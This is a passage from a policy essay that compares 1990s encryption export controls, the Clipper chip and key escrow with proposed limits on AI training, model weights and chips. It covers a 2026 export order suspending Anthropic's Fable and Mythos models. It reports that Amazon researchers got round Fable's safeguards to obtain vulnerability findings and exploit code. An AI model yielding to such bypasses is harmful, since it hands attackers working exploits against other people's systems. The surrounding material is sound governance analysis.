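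Supporters of the ban can reply that the protection has never been absolute. Fletcher acknowledged an exception for publications that would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. She cited, among other precedents, a 1979 case in which a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. If MIRI is right about superhuman AI, the damage could be worse than any bomb's. But the government would have to prove the danger of the particular publication. A paper that makes training a tenth cheaper brings a dangerous model closer only in combination with many other papers, so a judge could reasonably doubt that the damage was direct or immediate. The ban on publishing seems the most likely of the limits in MIRI's draft to lose in an American court.

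It is less clear whether free-speech law protects weights. Researchers release them so that others can check and build on their work, and judges in both *Bernstein* and *Junger* refused to deny code protection merely because it also performs a function. On the other hand, the courts protected source code because programmers read it, and nobody can read the numbers in a model like Kimi K3. Weights resemble object code, on which Fletcher gave no opinion. Most people who download weights want to use the model, just as Nelson thought most people wanted encryption code in order to encrypt.

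The case for applying export law to model weights is similarly mixed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But an open-weight developer could try to rely on the exemption for publicly available software, unless the government wrote a special rule for weights, as it did for encryption in 1996.

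A court that followed *Junger* would also make the government show that a ban on releasing weights would relieve a real harm "in a direct and material way", as the Sixth Circuit required. That is hard to show if anyone can download a comparable model from a Chinese company. Karn had made the same argument, pointing out that foreign websites already offered some of the ciphers on his disk. The government's lawyers replied that unlimited export would be a far greater threat than some code on the internet, and Richey ruled for the government. A court might accept that reply again, but every new copy abroad would make it less convincing and the ban harder to enforce.

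### The June 2026 order

A company that sells access to a hosted model lets customers send questions to its servers and get answers back, without publishing the model's code or weights. In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to restrict this kind of access.

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

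The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only routine defensive work. It later tested several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the single exploit.

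The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no details of their security concern. They ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

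Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can sign up for such a service with little more than an e-mail address and disguise their location with cheap software. The order also didn't stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

Officials had used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The government had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In this letter, officials cited two provisions. The first concerns military intelligence work in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The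 second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Even if these provisions covered the models, it was unclear whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question counted as an export. Under the old rule, disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner still counts as an export, even inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the case against applying this rule to Fable. Users never see the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had also decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release, and it treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

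The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train an imitation of it. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

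Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He found the legal framework plausible on its face and thought that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he too doubted that all remote use of a model was an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a likely reason for the awkward fit, which is that officials wanted to act on a safety concern at once and export control was the only legal tool available.

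EFF also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as restricting encryption, and that officials had acted without clear standards while leaving similar models alone. The 1990s cases better support the complaint about standards, because officials' unlimited discretion was central to the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Bernstein.

The comparison with publishing is weaker because Anthropic was selling a service, and the government could argue that it was restricting what the model could do to other people's computers, regardless of the ideas in its answers. Foreign customers would also have trouble relying on *Bernstein*, since Fletcher based her ruling on Bernstein's own right to speak and expressly set aside the rights of foreign listeners. Anthropic, or the American customers who also lost access, would have had a better claim,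 but only if a court accepted that a model's answers are speech.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has staff in Canada, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it wanted a judge to cancel the order. The company argued that no statute authorized the order. It relied partly on the Berman Amendment, which stops the President from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials" such as publications.

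Three days later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a limited set of American organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models and to report serious failures of its safeguards.

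Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on the order, so the government could issue a similar one, and nobody knows whether a court would uphold it.

Anthropic won a free-speech case in August 2026, but it concerned a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on how to use AI, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling protects what Anthropic says about government policy but does not establish that access to a model is speech.

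### Why the shutdown worked when the PGP investigation did not

Customs investigators spent almost three years on PGP and recovered none of the copies. Anthropic was able to disable Fable on the evening the order arrived because no user had a copy. If Anthropic had released the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to download them, and an order on 12 June could not have deleted their copies. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) presents this as the best argument for acting early, since a government cannot "un-export" a capability once it has spread.

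The difference also changes who benefits from slow courts. Delay helped PGP's publishers in the 1990s because people kept copying the program while officials and lawyers argued about it. In June 2026 customers had no access while the lawyers argued, so delay helped the government. The order lasted 18 days, and a company facing losses on that scale may prefer making concessions quickly to winning a judgment years later.

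But the shutdown affected only two models from one company. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have got the same exploit from several other models that week. An order to a company can cut off a model quickly, but the capability remains available if anyone else offers it.

### Running a large training job

MIRI's limit on training is much further from Bernstein's four pages of code. A company that trains a large model is running a program on thousands of chips. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would apply whether the company trained on poetry or chemical formulas. The company could still publish anything about its methods, unless another rule forbade that.

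The government's best argument comes from Fletcher's opinion, where she contrasted the encryption rules with a law requiring building permits, an example she took from the Supreme Court. A limit on computation looks much like such a law. An official could misuse a permit law to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant, but the law applies to everyone who builds, and the Court saw little danger of censorship in it.

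A developer could answer that a language model produces text and that building one requires training, so limiting training restricts the equipment for speech, as rationing printing presses would. AI scientists could add that they often cannot test an idea without a training run. These arguments might persuade a court to examine the rule closely, but the government would still have a strong case if it could show a serious danger and apply the same limit to everyone.

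The speech argument is stronger against the middle of MIRI's scale, where inspectors would have to approve each run and its methods. An inspector who can reject a run because of the ideas behind it has a power similar to that of the officials who could refuse Bernstein a licence. A flat ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP avoids this problem because the inspector would judge only a run's size. Published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would make the approvals easier to defend if the United States ever adopted such a scheme.

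Legal writers on computing power have tended to worry about other obstacles. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses privacy, trade secrets and resistance from companies, but does not mention free speech. For home computers, privacy would probably be the biggest legal difficulty, because officials would need to know what people were running at home. The encryption cases give little guidance on privacy. Fletcher suggested that controls on encryption might also affect Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches, but she did not resolve the question.

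### One country's constitution

The First Amendment restrains only American authorities, and an international halt would also need at least China to take part. Chinese officials could suppress a paper on training without violating the First Amendment, and other governments would be subject to their own speech laws. The US government would still be bound by the First Amendment if it signed a treaty, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

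The United States could therefore become the weak point in a worldwide ban on publishing AI research. If an American court struck down the ban, researchers in the United States could post their methods online, and people could read them even in countries that still enforced it. The improved PGP of 1992 spread the other way, from abroad into the United States. Such a ruling would do less to weaken the limits on chips and large training runs, because people who read the methods would still need the hardware.

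## Building the limit into the machine

A government that cannot stop people from copying a program can try to change the machines that run it. The Clinton administration tried this in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which it hoped would give telephone users strong encryption while letting police with a warrant listen in. Proposals for AI chips now include checking which country a chip is in, shutting chips off remotely and redesigning home computers so that they cannot train models. Opponents compare such controls to Clipper, but some resemble it much more closely than others.

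### How Clipper worked

The NSA designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, so an attacker would have had about 17 million times as many keys to try as with the 56-bit cipher that was then the US standard. The manufacturer sealed the cipher inside a tamper-resistant chip. Buyers could use Skipjack without learning how it worked, and other companies could not build a version that shut the police out.

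Every chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury. Each agency held an 80-bit number that looked random, and only someone with both numbers could reconstruct the key.

For each private call, the two telephones agreed on a new key. Each chip then sent a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. A further layer of encryption, using a key common to all Clipper chips, hid the block from ordinary eavesdroppers.

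Police with a warrant would tap the line, remove the outer layer with the common key and read the serial number. They would send it to both agencies with proof of their legal authority. Once each agency had released its part of the chip's permanent key, the police could combine the parts, recover the key for the call and decrypt the conversation. Because each agency held only one part, a single dishonest official could not obtain a key. But the permanent key never changed, so a key released for one investigation could in principle decrypt every call the chip had encrypted.

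### Why hardly anyone bought it

The government made Clipper a voluntary standard for federal agencies in February 1994 and hoped that its own purchases would make the chip cheap and common. AT&T had been about to sell a telephone scrambler with the older 56-bit cipher. The government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and ordered several thousand of the devices. They cost more than $1,000 each, and few private customers wanted one.

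A voluntary system could not do what the police needed, because a criminal who knew about the government's keys could buy a different product. Internal papers that the FBI released in 1995 at a privacy group's request show that its staff thought escrow would work only if a law required it in every encryption product. The administration never got such a law.

Secrecy made the chip harder to sell. Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after many outsiders have tried to break it, and Skipjack was classified. The government let five outside experts examine it in 1993, and they found no weakness, but everyone else had to take their word for it. They seem to have been right, because after the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, cryptographers soon broke slightly shortened versions but not the full cipher. Secrecy also tied Clipper to hardware, because anyone can take a program apart to see how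 it works. Customers had to buy a special chip, while PGP was free and ran on the computer they already owned.

The escrow feature was also flawed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat it. The administration was willing to let companies export Clipper devices, but foreign businesses and governments had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the U.S. government held.

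Clipper is weak evidence about whether a manufacturer can build a lasting limit into a chip. Blaze's result shows that this design was poor, but the product was failing commercially anyway, mostly because buyers had good alternatives. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, because very few companies can make advanced processors.

### The danger of keeping everyone's keys

After Clipper, officials gave up the secret chip but kept the idea of escrow. The easier export terms of 1996 were meant for products with key recovery, in which the keys would be stored by the customer's company or a licensed third party rather than a federal agency. In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Hal Abelson, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and Bruce Schneier, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined what it would take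 to give the police access safely, without addressing whether the police should have it.

Officials wanted access to conversations as well as stored files, at any hour and without the user's knowledge, usually within two hours of a request. Abelson and colleagues argued that these demands made the system dangerous in several ways.

- It would create a second route to the user's data, which the user could neither see nor guard.
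- A store of many people's keys would attract thieves and spies, and a bribed employee could do as much damage as a burglar.
- A well-designed system can throw away the key to a call when the call ends, so that nobody can decrypt a recording later. Key recovery requires someone to keep that key, or keep a way to reconstruct it.
- A worldwide system would have to cover thousands of products, thousands of police forces and millions of users. Staff would have two hours to decide whether a request from an unfamiliar police department was genuine.

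"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) concluded that nobody had the experience to build a secure key recovery system on the scale governments wanted, and that even an insecure one would be very expensive. It also questioned whether businesses had their own reasons to want one. A company may need a spare key to an employee's files if the employee leaves, but it rarely needs to decrypt an old telephone call.

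A later case supports the warning about a second route. For about ten months in 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek telephone exchanges to eavesdrop on more than a hundred people, including the prime minister. Investigators did not identify the intruders at the time.

These risks all come from keeping a secret that unlocks other people's data. A manufacturer can limit what a chip can do without keeping such a secret. If it leaves out a circuit, there is no key to steal, and nobody learns what the owner is working on. The 1997 argument therefore applies to an AI chip only to the extent that the control gives an outsider access to the chip or its data.

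### Nvidia's appeal to Clipper

In August 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cited Clipper in arguing against kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. American legislators had proposed tracking exported chips, and a few days before Nvidia published its article, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to answer claims that its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way in. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that there was a backdoor and called Clipper "a policy and technical failure". Nvidia argued that Clipper had created central weak points that an enemy could exploit, and that the mere existence of government access had made users trust their systems less. It said a kill switch would do the same, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

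The comparison works fairly well for kill switches. Nvidia's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models, and anyone who stole the power to disable them could do serious harm without reading any files. But Nvidia profits from selling chips, so it had a commercial reason to oppose controls on where they go. Its article also conflated kill switches with measures concerning chips' location, which were the subject of most of the legislation then under discussion.

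That legislation was the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced on 15 May 2025. It would require companies to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in forbidden countries, chiefly China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, replied to the bill's opponents in *The Chip Security Act* and gave three reasons why the bill was not another Clipper. Companies could check locations with a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware. The software would not read the user's data. And companies would run the checks openly and tell the government only when they found evidence of smuggling or tampering, while Clipper relied on a classified cipher.

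The point about data matters most, because it removes the secret that made escrow so dangerous. The point about hardware is weaker, because people can abuse a backdoor in software as well as one in a chip, and a change that needs only an update is also easier to extend later. The fund was too confident in saying that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the passage it quotes, the bill may not be read as *requiring* any mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. That wording would stop officials from using this law to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one and Congress could still pass another law.

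### Checking where a chip is

The most automatic check the bill allows relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a key stored inside it, and the computer times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second. If the reply comes back within that time, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

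The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy of location verification at about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

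In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later told MIT Technology Review in an interview that Nvidia staff had privately said they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But working prototypes already ran on the H100 chip, according to the Action Fund, and Nvidia had called location software technically feasible.

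Nvidia then made the argument about feasibility largely moot. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. Fifteen months earlier, the company had defended software tools on the ground that customers chose and controlled them. Now, under heavy political pressure, it was making one compulsory for a whole class of customer.

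The market for Nvidia's chips differs from Clipper's because accepting the tracking software could help buyers get the chips, whereas nobody in 1993 needed a Clipper telephone to obtain something more valuable. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a firm that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American export rules were another hurdle, but that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips.

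The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December to include it with two other bills on chip exports. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not yet been enacted.

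The March version is milder than either side's rhetoric suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who says she has no legal training, quotes its main clauses. The Commerce Department could accept periodic on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman objects that predictable audits would give smugglers time to prepare, and says that nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. The department would have a year to impose the basic checks, twice as long as in the original bill. It would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and, if it wanted them, up to two more to require them, so these might not arrive until about 2030.

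None of this limits training directly, and the bill covers only exported chips. A location check could help a body like MIRI's inspectorate find large collections of chips, and could show when chips had left a monitored building. It would add almost nothing for ordinary home computers, since officials already know that these are in people's homes and want to know what the machines are being used for.

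### Shutting chips off remotely

A remote shut-off would go further, and Clipper is a closer precedent for it. Some researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless they receive a signed digital licence at regular intervals. The licence would not reveal the owner's data. But someone would have to keep the key that signs the licences, and a thief who got it could license smuggled chips. If the system also accepted commands to stop a chip immediately, the thief could disable honest customers' machines.

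A careful designer could avoid some of the problems that Abelson and colleagues described. The police wanted a suspect's key secretly and within two hours, while a licensing office could act openly, take weeks over each decision and require several officials to sign. It could renew licences once a year and have no power to stop a chip between renewals. Governments could also split the signing key, much as Clipper split each chip's key between two agencies, so that neither Washington nor Beijing could use it alone. That might answer foreign buyers' objection that a rival government could turn off their equipment.

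Licensing would still be a poor way to control training at home. A government can refuse a licence to a data centre that has turned away inspectors, but to shut off a gaming PC that is training a forbidden model, it would first have to find that PC among millions. Shutting off all of them would stop the training, but it would also stop people from using their computers for anything else.

### A computer that runs everything except training

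The remaining option is to sell people computers that cannot train AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes this among its measures. It is a detailed story about the future, offered as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superhuman AI from 2030 to 2040. Manufacturers redesign consumer chips to be useless for training, and governments cap chip production.

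Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, gave the best-known argument against this kind of measure long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk in Berlin in December 2011, he said that nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. Every program, whether it plays music or copies it illegally, is made of the same few kinds of basic instruction. A manufacturer cannot remove the instructions for copying and leave the ones for playing, so it has to add another program that watches what the owner runs and blocks some of it. Many owners would remove that program if they could, so the manufacturer has to hide it or lock them out of part of their own machine, which led Doctorow to conclude that such limits always end in spyware.

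He was thinking mainly of copyright. In 2005, for example, the record company Sony BMG sold millions of CDs that secretly installed software on buyers' computers to prevent copying. The software hid its own files, and virus writers soon used it to hide theirs.

A former adviser to the US government on AI chip exports has made a similar case by contrasting chips with uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the fuel and leave everyone who uses the electricity alone. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and after months of looking, the adviser concluded that there was probably no technical way to block only the dangerous uses without intruding on everybody else. The adviser still supports some export controls, so this conclusion doesn't just reflect a general suspicion of regulation.

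A chip that can run a language model has nearly all the circuits needed to train one, because both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. To run a model, a computer multiplies the input by the model's weights, which takes about two operations per weight for each fragment of a word. To train the model, the computer does the same and then works backwards to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. Scientists use the same kind of multiplication to simulate molecules or the weather.

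But a government that wants to keep home computers below some level of training only needs hardware that is bad at training, not the perfect filter that Doctorow described. Training uses the same arithmetic as running a model, but with standard methods it needs about 16 bytes of fast memory per weight, compared with half a byte to run a compressed model. A model with 8 billion weights would take about 4 gigabytes to run and 128 to train, and the best gaming cards have 32. Large training runs also need many chips that constantly exchange results, while a small model can run on one.

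Chipmakers already exploit such differences. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed at the arithmetic used in training, but it reads its memory faster, which matters most when a model is producing text, so it is much worse at training models than at running them. Nvidia also limits its gaming cards, which typically run at one sixty-fourth of their normal speed when doing the high-precision arithmetic that some scientists need, whereas the H100 runs at half speed. The gaming cards lack most of the necessary circuits, so software cannot restore the speed.

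Doctorow's objection has little force against a missing circuit, because nothing has to watch the owner. It has much more force against a limit in software, which Nvidia has also tried. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected when its owner was mining the digital currency Ethereum and halved the mining speed. The company wanted to keep the cards available for gamers, and games ran normally. By May 2022 outsiders had restored full mining speed on most of the cards with this limit. Mining was also much easier to target than training is, because every miner had to follow the same fixed procedure exactly.

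The obvious way for a manufacturer to slow training is to leave out the special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. On the RTX 4090, a leading gaming card from 2022, those circuits are only about twice as fast, at a precision common in training, as the general circuits that draw the picture. Removing them would roughly halve training speed and spoil features that players use. Cutting memory or the speed of connections between cards would hinder training more, but it would also hurt people who edit film, run scientific simulations or want to use a larger AI model on their own machine.

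The H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, shows the risk of relying on one such cut. It did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

Slower hardware delays the day when a home computer suffices, and the length of the delay depends on how fast training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a chip that trains half as fast adds less than eight months. A chip ten times slower adds about two years, and one a hundred times slower adds about four. The machines people already own would keep their present speed until they wore out. Plan A also tries to slow research into better methods, which would lengthen each of these delays. Without that, designers would have to make new home computers even worse at training every few years,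 and they could do so only for methods they already knew about.

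## Limits set as numbers: key length and training computation

In the 1990s the United States limited the length of exported encryption keys and the speed of exported computers. Officials repeatedly raised both limits until ordinary products were no longer restricted. A limit on training computation that is meant to keep AI ability at a fixed level has to be lowered over time instead.

### The 40-bit limit

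In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to make it easier to export mass-market programs whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. According to the National Research Council, a program had to use the RC2 or RC4 cipher and had to prevent users from altering the cipher or lengthening the key. To check this, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the company had to send back the correct encrypted result. The department published the conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread in the long run, but they wanted to delay it. They also learned from the approval process what companies were building.

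Each bit in a key can be 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values.

| Key length | Possible keys |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 (65,536 times as many as 40 bits) |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 |

An attacker who tries keys one by one finds the right one, on average, halfway through the list. In January 1996, seven specialists pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) that the person encrypting typically needs little more computing for a 128-bit key than for a 40-bit key. Anyone willing to ignore the limit could therefore exceed it with little extra computing. AI training is very different, since a developer who goes from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP has to pay for a hundred times as much computation.

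Blaze and colleagues also estimated what an attack would cost. A $400 card carrying a reprogrammable chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at eight cents a key. A 56-bit key would take 19 days with $300,000 worth of such chips, or three hours with custom chips for the same money. They recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. Most of the difference came from Moore's law, which they took to mean that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so a key of fixed length loses one bit's worth of protection in that time.

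### Public key searches

Volunteers had publicly found 40-bit keys before Blaze and colleagues published their estimates. In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, posted a recording of a web session that Netscape's browser had protected with a 40-bit key, and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, succeeded in eight days. According to his Bugtraq announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken*, he used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions. Another team found the key at almost the same time.

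In 1997 RSA Data Security began offering prizes for finding keys of various lengths. On the day the contest opened, Goldberg (1997), a graduate student using idle machines at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had found the 40-bit key in under three and a half hours. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists the main searches, and the table gives those that best show the progress.

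| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | Under 3.5 hours | About a third |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | About 7,000 computers in all | 13 days | 58% |
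| June 1997 | 56 bits | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days | 52% |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation built the last machine, to rebut officials who said that a multimillion-dollar network of computers would need months to break each message encrypted with DES, the government's own 56-bit standard. The machine was an ordinary PC connected to a large array of custom chips. It cost less than $250,000, took under a year to build and tried 88 billion keys a second. Rambus' *DES Key Search* dates its success to 15 July 1998.

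Finding the key in 56 hours took some luck. The machine needed a little over nine days to try every 56-bit key, so an average search would have taken nearly five days. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken roughly 10^20 years.

The custom chips mattered more than the number of machines. In January 1999 the foundation combined its machine with nearly 100,000 PCs and found another 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999). The speeds Clayton gives imply that the PCs together did only about a quarter more work than the one machine. Whitfield Diffie said that nobody could use a huge internet collaboration to attack a real secret, because it cannot be hidden, but that a spy could run a machine like this one unnoticed.

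The government raised the key limit in steps. At the end of 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit products generally in 1998, the year the foundation's machine appeared. In January 2000 it allowed exports with any key length after a review. Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council had recommended a similar approach in 1996, freeing 56-bit products and then raising the limit from time to time.

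Faster computers explain only part of why the 40-bit limit was raised and then removed. To keep exports as hard to break as they were in 1992, officials would have needed to add only about five bits by 2000 to match Moore's law, for a limit of 45. They instead raised the limit to 56 and then removed it. Forty-bit keys had been too weak for commerce from early on, their harm to security outlasted the rule, and customers could get stronger products elsewhere. The limit's removal is therefore poor evidence that technical progress alone makes a numerical limit collapse.

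### Limits on computer speed

The government also restricted exports of fast computers, which foreign militaries could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured their speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *Changes in Controls Applied to the Export of High Performance Computers* (Johnson, 1998), presented to Congress on behalf of its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the early figures. The steps below are for sales to countries such as China and Russia, where the rules were strict but allowed sales.

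- 1993: exporters needed a licence from 195 MTOPS.
- February 1994: 1,500 MTOPS.
- January 1996: 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
- August 1999: 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). The military limit was to rise to 6,500 the following January.
- 2000: 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from October 28,000 for both groups, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).
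- January 2001: 85,000 MTOPS, in what the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) counts as the sixth revision.
- January 2002: 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1993 figure, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

In December 2003 the government went further and dropped the licence requirement for computers up to 190,000 MTOPS, except for exports to embargoed and sanctioned countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the change.

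When officials raised the limit, they usually said that cheap processors had made machines of that speed too common to control. In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration called computers up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable". A year later it merged the civilian and military limits because four-processor and eight-processor machines had become about equally easy to obtain or assemble. The 2002 limit corresponded to a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Each processor's share of that limit was about thirty times the speed that required a licence in 1993.

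GAO's auditors did not accept that officials had to raise the limits. In 1998 Johnson said that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to obey American rules, and that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from unrestricted foreign sources. In 2002 GAO contacted the ten companies that the President had named as makers of 32-processor Itanium servers and found that only one was making them. The administration had relied on the industry's claims without checking them independently. So officials gave up at least some control before market conditions forced them to. Congress had tried to slow the increases with a law of November 1997 that required the President to justify each one, but five of the seven came afterwards.

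The State Department had a better argument, that buyers could link permitted computers together. In December 2000 GAO itself reported that people had reached 70,000 MTOPS by joining uncontrolled machines, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The Defense Department countered in an analysis that such a cluster was less capable than one fast computer. Both could be right, because some calculations divide easily among machines while others require the machines to communicate constantly.

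The unit of measurement, MTOPS, also eventually failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted simple operations that ordinary processors had begun to perform in bulk for sound and video. This overstated the scientific power of cheap machines by up to a factor of two and made them look like specialised supercomputers. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave three times as much weight to a class of specialised processors. Officials set the new limit at 0.75 "weighted teraFLOPS", which exempted the kind of cluster Chinese groups could already build. They expected fewer licence applications and less trouble for people with personal computers.

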